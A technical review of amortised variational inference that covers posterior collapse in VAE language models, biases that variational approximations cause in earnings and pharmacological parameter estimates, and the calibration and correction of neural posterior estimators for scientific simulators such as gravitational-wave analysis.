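On Yahoo, the plain language model scored 329.1 nats (lower is better). Ordinary training gave a negative bound of 330.2 with a KL penalty of 0.01, and semi-amortised training with 20 refinement steps gave 327.5 with a penalty of 7.19. Refining the inference network's outputs without passing the gradient back through the refinement also kept the latent variable in use, with a penalty of 7.80, but the negative bound was 330.5, no better than the language model, so using the latent variable did not by itself make the model better at modelling text.

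The improvement could have come from better inference at test time. To check, Kim and colleagues discarded the inference networks and fitted z to each test text from a random start. This improved the ordinary model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) only from 62.7 to 62.3, compared with 60.4 for the full semi-amortised system. So the decoder itself had stopped using z by the end of ordinary training, and better inference could not reverse that.

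Each refinement step requires another pass through the decoder, so the method took He and colleagues 10 to 15 times as long as ordinary training. In their tests on text, it also collapsed when trained without annealing. They used ten refinement steps, which may be too few to reach the posterior from a starting point close to the prior.

Zhu and colleagues found a remedy that needs much less computation. They normalise the network's means so that each latent variable's mean has a fixed variance γ² across a batch of texts, which prevents the network from returning the same output for every text. With n latent variables, the average KL penalty is at least nγ²/2, or 5.76 nats for 32 variables and γ = 0.6. Training took 4% longer than usual on Yahoo and 2% longer on Yelp. The best negative log-likelihoods, 326.7 on Yahoo and 355.9 on Yelp, equalled those from extra inference updates with annealing.

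Some ways of forcing the penalty up do not make the network's outputs carry any information. An earlier method, δ-VAE, restricts those outputs so that the penalty can never reach zero. In Zhu and colleagues' Yahoo tests, its penalty was 3.2 nats and its negative log-likelihood was 330.7, but its mutual information was zero.

Collapse harms the latent variable as a description of the text much more than it harms the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the sentiment of Yelp reviews from the network's means. With 100 labelled reviews, accuracy was 66.1% after ordinary training, 80.9% after extra inference updates and 88.8% with normalised means. With 10,000 labels, the three accuracies were within two points of one another.

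### Collapse with exact inference

Collapse can occur even with exact inference, so lag cannot be the whole explanation. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a model in which x is a linear function of z plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². In one dimension, x = wz + noise has variance w² + σ². If the data have variance 2 and σ² is fixed at 1, maximum likelihood gives w² = 1. If σ² is fixed at 3, the noise alone has more variance than the data, so the best w is 0 and the model ignores z. The posterior is exact in both cases, so the collapse in the second case comes from the likelihood.

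They also proved that training this linear model on the bound, with a linear encoder, adds no local maxima that the likelihood lacks. If the columns of the decoder's weight matrix are at right angles, a Gaussian with independent coordinates can match the posterior exactly, and the bound equals the log-likelihood. Otherwise, a tiny rotation of the latent space can bring the columns closer to right angles. This raises the bound because it shrinks the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood without changing the likelihood. When training also learns σ², the collapsed solutions generally stop being maxima, and training can escape them.

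Neural decoders behaved similarly in experiments on MNIST digits with 200 latent variables. When σ² was fixed, 90% of the variables collapsed at a value of 10, 27% at 1, and none at 0.01. When σ² was learned, the starting value still mattered, with 74% collapsing from a start of 10 and 48% from a start of 1. The learned run that started at 1 had the best bound of all, so a good model can leave many of its variables unused.

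*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) attributes posterior collapse to the difficulty of training deep autoencoders. Dai and colleagues trained plain autoencoders, with no KL penalty and no randomness, on Fashion-MNIST with 1 to 10 hidden layers. The training error fell at first and then rose with depth. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so the optimiser must have got stuck. In a variational autoencoder with the same networks, the best noise variance equals the average reconstruction error, so poor reconstruction leads to a large variance, which weakens the reconstruction term relative to the KL penalty. The paper proves that above some finite variance, collapse achieves a better objective value than the decoder's current solution. It also proves that even a very slight nonlinearity in the decoder can create a collapsed local optimum on a dataset that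 the model could reconstruct perfectly.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) gives a more general result: the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood p(x | z) is the same for every z. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the posterior is the prior multiplied by p(x | z)/p(x), which equals 1 for every z exactly when the likelihood does not depend on z. The paper's example is a mixture of two clusters with a decoder flexible enough to turn one cluster into any distribution. One solution matches each fitted cluster to a real one, and another fits both clusters to the whole dataset. Both reach the maximum likelihood, but in the second the cluster label gives no information about the data point.

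### Which explanation fits text

The theorem describes the state in which training ends, but not how training got there. Wang and colleagues say that it does not cover cases where the approximate posterior has collapsed and the exact one has not. He and colleagues' points were in this state when they were spread along the horizontal line.

The other explanations make different predictions. If the lag causes collapse, extra updates to the inference network should prevent it with everything else unchanged. If the likelihood causes collapse, better inference should make no difference, and a collapsed model should fit at least as well as one that uses z. If deep autoencoders are the cause, collapse should get worse with depth, and annealing should not help.

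On Yahoo and Yelp, extra inference updates prevented collapse, and the models that used z had higher likelihoods than the collapsed ones. Slow enough annealing also prevented collapse. The networks had only one recurrent layer each, which counts against depth as the cause of collapse there. Lucas and colleagues' mechanism has no direct equivalent in text models, because a text decoder outputs word probabilities and has no noise variance to set too high.

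For images with Gaussian noise, the evidence suggests that collapse comes from the model itself rather than from inference lag. Lucas and colleagues went from no collapse to 90% by changing only σ², and extra inference updates could not repair a model whose best solution is collapsed. They also found that the variables usually collapsed again after annealing ended. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude autoregressive decoders, whose collapse they treat as a separate type in which the likelihood can still be good. So the explanations mostly concern different models, and inference lag is the best supported one for text.

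Wang and colleagues' own text experiment fits this view. They built a decoder that cannot ignore z, because different values of z always give different distributions over texts. On a sample of the Yahoo data, it had a KL penalty of 7.2 nats, compared with 1.6 for the extra inference updates, but its log-likelihood was slightly lower (−519.5 against −518.6). Its log-likelihood was also lower on Yelp (−634.2 against −631.0). Preventing collapse by design made the model use the latent variable more, but did not produce a better model of text. On Fashion-MNIST, the same approach had a log-likelihood 6 nats higher.

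A more direct test of the lag would be to train He and colleagues' scalar model on its exact posterior, which the grid already provides. If the model still collapsed, the inference network could not be the cause.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly added to the argument that the likelihood causes posterior collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, show that collapse begins in neural models when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. This is the rule from the one-dimensional example, where the threshold was 2. They conclude that collapse is "not merely an optimization failure". *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) reaches a similar view from factor analysis, a linear model with a tractable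 posterior, whose latent variables remain uncertain unless there are many observed variables. Adding layers increases the uncertainty. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, pursue the same goal as Wang and colleagues' decoder, but use an extra loss term instead of a special architecture and test it on images.

Posterior collapse still occurs in text models. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder that compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, so that a language model can predict one vector at a time. Some of the 128 dimensions collapsed to the prior. The remedy was a method from 2016 that stops rewarding reductions in a dimension's KL penalty below a fixed floor.

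Posterior collapse is also a problem for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly denoising a whole sequence. *Variational Autoencoding Discrete Diffusion with Enhanced Dimensional Correlations Modeling* (2025) introduces VADD, which adds a latent variable to such a model. *E-MoE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports that VADD's KL penalty fell to about 0.14 nats per token despite annealing, and calls this close to collapse. That is still about twice the per-token penalty of He and colleagues' best model on Yahoo, so whether it counts as close to collapse depends heavily on what one expects the latent variable to do. The competing design uses a discrete latent variable, and its penalty settled at about 0.65 nats per token without annealing.

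Other work changes the decoder or drops the inference network. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) hides earlier words from the decoder and carries the order of the text in a sequence of latent variables, so the decoder cannot predict well without them. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* fits a separate Gaussian to every training sequence with 16 gradient steps, and credits this with avoiding collapse. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that separate fitting may not be enough alone. When they fitted each Yahoo text from a random start, the KL penalty was 0.16 nats with 10 steps, 0.41 with 20 and only 1.01 with 40. The math reasoning model also has a short context window, which limits how much its decoder can learn from earlier words and may explain part of the difference.

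## Parameter estimates in economics and mixed-effects models

A text decoder that ignored its latent variable lost only a nat or two of likelihood, and people rarely interpret the individual weights of an LSTM. An economist who fits a model of earnings wants the parameters themselves, because they determine, for example, how much of a pay rise remains after five years. A pharmacologist wants to know how much patients differ in how fast they clear a drug. A shifted parameter estimate gives both of them a wrong answer, even if the model still predicts well. Chen notes that statisticians typically start from a scientifically motivated generative model, whereas deep-learning practitioners often design the encoder first.

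### Why the bound weakens dependence

In a time-series model, each latent state depends on the one before it, but the usual low-compute approximation treats the states as independent given the data. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, analysed simple models of this kind and found systematic biases in variational EM's parameter estimates.

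Two latent variables are enough to see where the bias comes from. Suppose that their posterior is Gaussian and that its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, has 1s on the diagonal and −r off it. Then r is the correlation between the two variables, and each has variance 1/(1 − r²). Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, begin with this kind of problem, fitting an independent Gaussian to a correlated one. If the approximation has the right means and variances s₁ and s₂, its KL divergence to the posterior is

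½ [ s₁ + s₂ − 2 − log s₁ − log s₂ − log(1 − r²) ]

This is smallest when s₁ and s₂ are both 1, which leaves

gap = −½ log(1 − r²)

The gap is 0.14 nats at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.9.

The best independent approximation has variance 1 for every r, although the true variance is 5.3 at r = 0.9. The approximation's variance therefore stays the same as the fit gets worse. Turner and Sahani describe this as a failure to propagate uncertainty through time, and show that the uncertainty can appear smallest where the approximation is poorest.

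Learning is biased because r depends on the model's parameters. Parameters that lower r from 0.9 to 0.5 raise the bound by 0.69 nats per observed pair, even if they leave the likelihood unchanged. The estimate ends up where lowering r any further would reduce the log-likelihood as much as it shrinks the gap between the log-likelihood and the bound. At that point the estimated dependence is weaker than the true one. More data does not remove this bias, because every new observation adds its own gap.

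### When a simpler approximation biases less

Turner and Sahani also found that a fully independent approximation can bias the parameters less than a structured one, which keeps some of the dependence. The structured approximation's gap is never larger, but the bias comes from how the gap changes with the parameters.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two latent series each have variance 1 and the same persistence λ, the correlation between one moment and the next. At two successive moments, someone observes the sum of the two series plus noise of variance 1. The true λ is 0.9 and there is unlimited data. Everything is Gaussian, so one can calculate the gap and the estimate exactly:

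| Dependence that the approximation keeps | Gap at λ = 0.9 (nats) | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (exact inference) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Over time, within each series | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Between the two series, at each moment | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| None | 1.13 | 0.40 |

Compared with the fully independent approximation, one that keeps only the dependence between the series has a slightly smaller gap but gives a much worse estimate of λ. Ignoring the dependence over time lowers the estimate, as in the two-variable calculation. The two series also depend on each other, because once their sum is known, a high value of one implies a low value of the other. If the approximation already ignores the dependence over time, ignoring this one too adds 0.29 nats to the gap at λ = 0 but less than 0.03 at λ = 0.9. Because the added gap is smaller at higher λ, it raises the estimate and partly offsets the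 downward bias, so the fully independent approximation does better. Ignoring only the dependence between the series leaves a gap that hardly changes with λ, so the estimate is just slightly too low, at 0.87.

### How long a pay rise lasts

Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026), in *Indirect Variational Inference*, measured the bias in a standard model of earnings. In this model, a person's log earnings in a given year are the sum of a persistent component and a transitory shock, such as a one-off bonus. The persistent component is ρ times its value the year before, plus a random innovation. They simulated 30,000 people over six years, with parameters close to estimates from US survey data, and tried to recover those parameters by training on the bound. A neural network took each person's six observations as input and returned a Gaussian over the six values of the persistent component. They varied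 how much dependence between years that Gaussian could have.

The table shows estimates of three parameters. Their model lets the size of the innovations vary with earnings, and its column gives the value when the persistent component is at its average of zero.

| Approximate posterior | Persistence ρ | Innovations (standard deviation) | Transitory shocks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
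| Any Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian, direct links between adjacent years only | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Independent years | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Model without transitory shocks | 0.69 | 0.36 | none |

With a persistence of 0.90, 59% of a shock to the persistent component remains after five years, compared with only 25% at a persistence of 0.76. Someone designing unemployment insurance would draw quite different conclusions from the two figures. The independent approximation did only a little better than a model that leaves out transitory shocks.

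For this model, Balke and colleagues derive a general version of the two-variable gap, which depends on the parameters but not the data and increases with persistence. Putting their numbers into this formula gives a gap of about 0.45 nats per person at the true parameters, where the equivalent of r for two adjacent years in the middle of the panel is about 0.35. At the biased estimates, these fall to about 0.03 nats and 0.10. Smaller transitory shocks contribute to the fall, because each observation then pins down its own year's state more tightly and the neighbouring years matter less. Cheema proves a related result in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*. When a model also learns the rule by which the state evolves, treating the rule and the states as independent biases the estimate of the innovations' size.

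Balke and colleagues also fitted a separate independent Gaussian to each person, and the bound hardly rose, so the amortisation gap was negligible. With either method the bound peaked near a persistence of 0.76, while the log-likelihood peaked at 0.90. The error came from the family of distributions, not the neural network, so a larger network would not have helped. This model is an easy case for amortisation, though, because the true posterior mean is a linear function of the six observations and the posterior covariance is the same for everyone.

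They also give an approximate formula for the bias, the slope of the gap divided by the curvature of the bound. The bound is flat in a parameter that the data determine only weakly, so the same slope biases its estimate more.

An unrestricted Gaussian was enough here because the true posterior is Gaussian, but it was not enough in a more realistic version with heavy-tailed transitory shocks, where most shocks are tiny and a few are very large. The tail parameter is 1 for a normal distribution and lower for heavier tails. Its true value was 0.47, but the estimate was 0.81 with six years of data and 0.92 with forty, so the learned shocks were much closer to normal than the real ones.

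### Correcting the estimate by simulation

Wainwright's compensating errors would justify keeping the wrong persistence if the model were only ever going to make predictions through the same approximation. Balke and colleagues need the true value, and their method, indirect variational inference, gets it from the biased one. It treats the biased estimate as a statistic of the data, like an average, and works out which true parameters would produce it:

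1. Fit the real data with the approximation. In the simulation this gives a persistence of 0.76.
2. Take these estimates as a guess at the true parameters and simulate a new panel from the model.
3. Fit the simulated panel with the same approximation. This shows what the method returns when the guess is the truth.
4. If the result differs from the estimate on the real data, move the guess by a fraction of the difference, in the direction that should close it.
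5. Repeat until the simulated panel gives the same estimate as the real one.

Suppose, using invented intermediate numbers, that a panel simulated with a persistence of 0.76 gives an estimate of 0.61. This is 0.15 too low, so adding 0.6 of the shortfall raises the guess by 0.09 to 0.85. If the next panel gives 0.70, the guess rises to about 0.89. The guess stops changing at 0.90, where the simulated panel gives 0.76. In the actual experiment, ten rounds starting from the independent approximation brought all the parameters to within about 0.01 of their true values.

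The method never computes the likelihood, but it does require different true parameters to give different biased estimates. Otherwise step 5 has no unique answer. If the biased estimate barely responds to the true parameter, a small sampling error in the biased estimate becomes a large error in the corrected one. The rounds of simulation must also converge, which is more likely when the approximation is already good, and each round requires fitting the model again to simulated data. Because the simulated panels come from the model, the correction removes the error due to approximate inference but not the error due to a wrong model.

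Correcting the unrestricted Gaussian worked well on the harder simulations too. The corrected estimate of the tail parameter was 0.47, its true value, with both six and forty years of data. In another version, people differed in how variable their transitory shocks were, and the true spread of these differences was 0.29. The independent approximation gave 0.13, the unrestricted Gaussian 0.23 and the corrected estimate 0.26, so some bias remained.

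Balke and colleagues then applied the method to 741 US households with annual earnings from 1980 to 1989. All three approaches gave a highly persistent component (0.94 with independent years, 1.01 with an unrestricted Gaussian and 1.00 after correcting the Gaussian), but many other estimates differed. One parameter measures how far a transitory shock carries over into the next year. The independent approximation put it at −0.26, which would mean that a good year tends to be followed by a bad one. The unrestricted Gaussian gave 0.35, and the corrected estimate was 0.26, with a standard error of 0.03. Correction also raised the estimate of how much households differ in the variability of their transitory shocks from 0.40 to 0.58. The true values for these households are unknown, so the evidence for the corrected figures comes from the simulations.

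### Estimating how patients differ

Drug developers face a similar problem with nonlinear mixed-effects models, which they use to choose doses and support applications to regulators. Each patient has individual parameters, such as the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, and these are the latent variables. The population parameters describe the typical patient, the spread between patients and the measurement error. Standard software either simplifies the model or samples each patient's parameters from the posterior with a long random walk. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, analyse a faster method that uses an inference network instead. The decoder is the pharmacological model, usually a set of differential equations, so any co-adaptation directly affects the estimated population parameters.

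Each iteration of the algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the network, uses the network's output to update running averages of some summary statistics, and then sets the population parameters to the values that best fit those averages.

Their theorem on imperfect inference uses δ, the distance between the network's output and the best Gaussian for each patient. If δ does not converge to zero, training may not reach a point where the bound is flat, but the theorem guarantees that the slope of the bound keeps returning to a level no higher than a constant times δ. Near a clear maximum, the population parameters also end up within some distance of that maximum. This distance is proportional to δ and is larger when the maximum is flatter.

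The square root enters when one expresses δ in nats. Close to its peak, the bound is shaped roughly like a parabola, so an output that is δ away from the best one lowers the bound by an amount proportional to δ². Turned round, a loss of G nats corresponds to a distance of about √G. Rohleff and Schropp split this loss into the amortisation gap, which would remain with the best possible setting of the network, and an optimisation gap, which arises because training has not found that setting. The error left in learning is therefore at most of the order of

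√(amortisation gap + optimisation gap)

At this rate, the error is hard to train away, because cutting the two gaps a hundredfold reduces the limit only tenfold. But this is an upper limit with an unknown constant, and the actual harm can be much smaller. The limit also measures only the distance from the best value of the bound, so it leaves out the approximation gap, which can shift the parameters further from the maximum of the likelihood.

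The theorem assumes that the pharmacological model is smooth and bounded, that the network's outputs stay within fixed limits, and that the step sizes shrink at a standard rate. The most demanding assumption is that each patient's data determine a best Gaussian that is at least locally unique, with the bound decreasing clearly in every direction away from it. Rohleff and Schropp argue that this usually holds because developers remove parameters that the data cannot identify. The assumption would be doubtful for a trial with only one or two blood samples per patient. The theorem does not assume that training the network succeeds, but their companion result, which shows convergence to a stationary point of the bound, requires the network's error to vanish. They note that the usual practice of taking a fixed number of gradient steps does not satisfy this requirement.

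They tested the theory on a classic dataset on theophylline, an asthma drug, which has ten blood concentrations for each of 12 people. Each person has only three latent variables, so they could compute the likelihood and the best Gaussians almost exactly. The table gives totals over all 12 people, in nats.

| Training | Log-likelihood | Amortisation plus optimisation gap | Remaining slope of the log-likelihood |
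|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, inference network | −167.97 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Bound, separate Gaussian per person | −167.88 | 2.49 | 2.1 |
| Importance weighting, inference network | −167.83 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| Maximum likelihood | −167.83 | | 0 |

The slope stayed well away from zero when the model was trained on the bound, as the theorem allows. Most of the gap remained when each person had a separate Gaussian, so it came mainly from noisy training and only partly from sharing one network. The model trained with the network had a total log-likelihood only 0.14 nats below the maximum, while analysts usually want an improvement of about 1.9 nats before they accept one extra parameter.

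The approximation gap was only 0.06 nats, and the parameters that maximise the bound matched the maximum-likelihood ones to three digits. With ten measurements per person the posteriors are nearly Gaussian, so this dataset is an easy test. Even so, the slope of the log-likelihood was 0.048 at the maximum of the bound, because the small gap changes with the parameters.

The third row of the table uses Rohleff and Schropp's remedy, which computes the summary statistics from K weighted draws per person (ten in this experiment), as in the wake phase of reweighted wake-sleep. They prove that the remaining slope of the log-likelihood keeps returning to a level no higher than a constant divided by K. They assume that the running averages stay within reasonable limits, but make no assumption about how well the network has trained.

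The draws come from a t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian and is centred on the network's output. In the two-variable example, the best independent Gaussian is narrower than the posterior, so draws from it rarely reach the outer parts, and the few that do get enormous weights. Once r reaches 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite. Heavier tails keep the weights bounded, but a poor network still makes the constant larger, so the algorithm needs more draws for the same accuracy.

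## Inference networks trained on a scientific simulator

In most of the cases so far, training changed the generative model, so errors in inference could spread to it. Scientists often start instead with a simulator that they wrote and keep fixed during training. For example, physicists can simulate the gravitational waves from two merging black holes, given fifteen numbers such as the masses, the spins and the distance. These numbers are the latent variables, and a prior over them and the simulator together make up the generative model. Astronomers want the posterior over these numbers given a real signal.

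Neural posterior estimation trains a network to approximate the posterior over a simulator's parameters given an observation. Training minimizes the forward KL on simulated pairs of parameters and observations, as in the sleep phase of wake-sleep, except that the simulator stays fixed. Scientists then give the trained network a real observation. Training never needs the likelihood of an observation, which many simulators can't compute because the same output can arise through a huge number of combinations of internal random events.

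In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) trained a normalising flow on about a million simulated waveforms. Training took 96 hours on one graphics processor. The trained flow draws thousands of approximate posterior samples in about a second, whereas conventional sampling takes hours to days per event.

The inference network's errors can make the posterior wrong, but they cannot change the simulator, so the model and inference stay separate. They also stay separate if a fixed neural approximation replaces a slow simulator, as in Srivastava, Hazra and Dubbaku (2026), *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems*, but the approximation's own errors then affect every posterior.

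### Overconfident posteriors

The objective is lowest at the true posterior if simulations are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. When simulations are limited, the network can overfit by concentrating too tightly around the parameters that generated each training example. Its posteriors for new observations are then too narrow, whereas the forward KL makes them too wide when the approximating family is too simple.

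Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested how common this is. They argue that posteriors that are too narrow do more harm to science than ones that are too wide, because a narrow posterior can rule out the true value, while a wide one only fails to rule out false values. They measured expected coverage, which is how often the smallest region to which the network gives, for example, 95% probability contains the parameters that produced the simulated observation. Over many simulations, that region should contain them 95% of the time. If the true posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the network gets the mean right but returns a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% region contains the true parameter only 83% of the time.

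Hermans and colleagues compared seven algorithms on seven problems, including epidemics, predators and prey, streams of stars and gravitational waves. The number of simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For the two amortised algorithms, they trained five networks for each number of simulations and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other five algorithms fit one observation at a time, so they had to repeat the procedure for 300 observations.

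Every algorithm gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and with methods that fit one observation at a time, but a large simulation budget did not reliably prevent it. Some of those methods work in rounds, using the current posterior to choose new simulations. If an early posterior wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds may never simulate them, which reinforces the error.

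Evaluating an amortised method took about 200 days of processor time, compared with about 2,800 for a method that fits one observation at a time. Amortisation therefore makes overconfidence much easier to find. Averaging the posteriors of five networks gave consistently higher coverage than using a single network, though coverage was sometimes still too low. Hermans and colleagues inferred at most three parameters, and they expect similar or worse results with more.

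### What later work changed

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes several remedies. One, balancing, was first used on networks that learn to tell matched pairs (parameters and the observation they produced) from mismatched ones. It penalises the network unless its average probabilities of "matched" on the two kinds of pair add up to 1. Balanced networks were usually well calibrated or slightly underconfident, but balancing may not be enough when simulations are very scarce. Delaunoy then averages over many plausible settings of the network's weights. This gave conservative posteriors with as few as about ten simulations, although it can need far more simulations than an ordinary network to become equally informative.

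Relabelling a trained network's regions can also recalibrate it. In the Gaussian example, the network's 99.5% region contains the truth 95% of the time, so one can report it as the 95% region. Conformal prediction uses this idea to guarantee coverage with a finite number of test simulations, but only on average over observations.

Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, find that overconfidence is still common when simulations are limited. They trained the network against the worst case among distributions close to the simulated data, which improved coverage on standard test problems.

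### What calibration cannot detect

A network can have good coverage and still produce bad posteriors. Coverage is an average over observations, so a network's 80% regions could have the right coverage while containing the truth 63% of the time for half of the observations and 97% for the other half. *Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, 2026) points out that coverage tests are also insensitive to the posterior's shape, so a network can pass them despite systematic errors in the tails.

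A network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) found in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* that their network often returned the prior for one of the fifteen parameters, the phase of the wave.

Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, explain how training can get stuck with an uninformative summary. One part of the network compresses the observation into a list of summary numbers, and another turns the summary into a posterior. If the summary contains nothing about a parameter at first, the second part learns to ignore the entries that could describe it. Those entries then receive almost no gradient, so they stay uninformative. This resembles posterior collapse in text models,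 but here the generative model is fixed, so only the posterior gets worse.

The diagnostic compares the summaries with posterior means from a slower reference method. It finds the combination of parameters that the summaries predict worst and reports the correlation. A low correlation means the summaries are at fault, while a correlation near 1 alongside a bad posterior suggests the fault is in the part of the network that turns summaries into a posterior. Training some of the summary numbers to predict the posterior mean closed the gap with the reference method in all but one of the case studies.

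### Real data that the simulator does not produce

The network learns what to return for observations like the simulated ones, but real observations can differ because simulators leave things out. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) argues that modellers should treat simulators as idealised versions of the real process.

When a real observation is unlike the simulated training data, two separate errors can follow. The simulator may be wrong, so that even its exact posterior is misleading. The network may also return something far from that exact posterior, because training did not constrain its output for such an observation. A conventional sampler avoids the second error because it evaluates the likelihood at the real observation. The second error can be large even when the observation barely differs from a simulated one. *Adversarial robustness of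 amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) showed that almost invisible, deliberately chosen changes to the data can drastically alter the predicted posterior.

Coverage tests on simulated data cannot reveal either error, because the test observations come from the same simulator as the training data. One can instead draw parameters from the network's posterior, simulate new data from them and compare these with the real observation. A mismatch shows that the simulator or the network is at fault, but not which one.

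Another approach trains the network so that its summaries of real and simulated data have similar distributions. According to Olischläger and colleagues, this changes the target from the exact posterior to a posterior given adjusted data. If more expensive measurements can provide the parameters for a few real observations, those observations would give a more direct correction.

### Weighting against the known likelihood

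For gravitational waves, the likelihood is computable, though slow, so Dax and colleagues could correct the network's samples. They use the likelihood to give each sample the same kind of weight, w, as in reweighted wake-sleep, but to correct the posterior instead of the model. The weights also give a measure of the network's accuracy, the sample efficiency:

efficiency = (sum of w)² / (n × sum of w²)

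This is 100% if all n weights are equal and 1/n if a single sample has all the weight.

For the event GW151012, weighting reduced the average difference between the network's posteriors for single parameters and a conventional sampler's from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats. Over 42 black-hole mergers, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one waveform model and 4.4% with a slower one. Analysis with the slower model took about ten hours per event, whereas a conventional sampler would have needed several months.

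Low efficiency also flagged data unlike the training simulations. Efficiency was about 0.001% on a recording that contained a burst of detector noise and no signal, and about 0.01% on data deliberately altered to mislead the network. But low efficiency does not identify the cause, since it also occurred for events near the edge of the prior.

High efficiency does not prove that the network covers the whole posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, and the network reproduces one perfectly but never samples the other. All the weights are then equal and the efficiency is 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. Training on the forward KL makes this unlikely, but it can still happen with finite training.

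Weighting also corrects towards the posterior under the assumed likelihood, which may be wrong. Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to artificial Gaussian noise and to real detector noise. With real noise, the weighted posteriors were slightly overconfident in the tails, which the researchers attribute to the likelihood's assumption of Gaussian noise. The efficiencies were nearly the same for both kinds of noise, so they did not indicate this problem. The test for overconfidence was imprecise, with the equivalent of only about 15 independent samples per signal.

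On 38 real events, the network had a median efficiency of 7%, and 29 events exceeded 1%, the paper's threshold for good efficiency. Getting 10,000 weighted samples took between 3 minutes and 35 hours, depending on the efficiency.

When the efficiency is too low, one can refine the network for a single event. In *Tuning neural posterior estimation for gravitational wave inference*, Kolmus, Janquart and colleagues (2024) raised the efficiency from nearly 0% to between 10% and 80% within ten minutes. Pinchbeck and colleagues propose a few extra training steps on the event's own data, perhaps as few as ten. Weighting the samples afterwards still targets the same posterior, so refinement cannot make the corrected answer wrong as long as the refined network covers the whole posterior. Refinement under the reverse KL puts this coverage at risk, because it can drop a peak while raising the efficiency.

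### Alternating learned updates

Some models have too many latent variables for a single network. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, analysed 5,015 participants in decision-making experiments. Each had six parameters, and population parameters brought the total to 30,402. Their method trains a network to infer one participant's parameters from that participant's data and the current population parameters. It then alternates between two steps:

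1. Draw every participant's parameters from the network.
2. Update the population parameters by conventional sampling, given the participants' parameters.

One pass through both steps is a sweep. Repeating the sweep with exact draws in step 1 is Gibbs sampling, which converges to the joint posterior. Learned draws make it converge to a different distribution, and no later step corrects the difference.

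Stevenson and colleagues prove two results about that difference. Let D be the KL divergence from the exact to the learned draws, summed over one sweep and averaged over the true posterior. By Proposition 1, if a chain starts at the true posterior, then after t sweeps the KL divergence from the posterior to the chain's distribution is at most tD, and no probability is wrong by more than √(tD/2). If D is 0.001 nats, the bound on the error is 0.07 after ten sweeps, but after 2,000 sweeps it is 1, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

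Proposition 2 shows that there are posteriors for which the sampler settles on an almost completely different distribution, however small D is. The proof uses two binary variables, which I call A and B, and a small number ε that sets how rare B is.

 With ε = 0.01, the posterior is:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 0.9804 | 0.0098 |
| A on | 0.000001 | 0.0098 |

The network updates A, and an exact step updates B. The network is exact when B is off. When B is on, A should be on half the time, but the network turns it on 99.99% of the time.

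With exact updates, B turns on about once in 100 sweeps and stays on for about two, because the update sets A to off half the time and B then almost always turns off too. The network almost always sets A to on, which keeps B on for about 5,000 sweeps. The sampler therefore has B on 98% of the time instead of the correct 2%.

The average error doesn't reveal this because it gives little weight to rare conditions. The network's error when B is on is 3.9 nats, but B is on only 2% of the time under the true posterior, so D is just 0.077 nats. With ε = 0.001, D falls to 0.012 nats, but the result gets worse, at 99.8% when the true value is 0.2%. Running the chain for longer doesn't help because it has converged to the wrong distribution.

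One useful check is to start the sampler at the parameters that generated a simulated dataset and run a few sweeps. Exact updates would leave the joint distribution of parameters and data unchanged, so a systematic drift over many datasets reveals an error. In the example, a single sweep raises the share of time that B is on from 2.0% to 2.9%. Stevenson and colleagues used such checks to decide where the network needed more training.

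In practice their sampler was much more accurate than the worst case. On mathematics scores from 256,416 pupils in 54 countries, a classifier could barely tell its population parameters from those of an exact sampler (50.8% accuracy, where 50% is chance). With the school and country parameters included, accuracy rose to 76.4%. On bicycle hire at 200 stations in New York, the population means were within 0.26 posterior standard deviations of a reference sampler's. The classifier still separated the full sets of parameters perfectly, probably because of a small, consistent bias in one parameter for each station and week.

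### Where the danger to learning returns

The simulator stays fixed, but scientists often want to learn how its parameters vary across a population. That distribution is part of the generative model and is learned from the network's estimates, so errors in inference can bias it, as they biased the earnings model.

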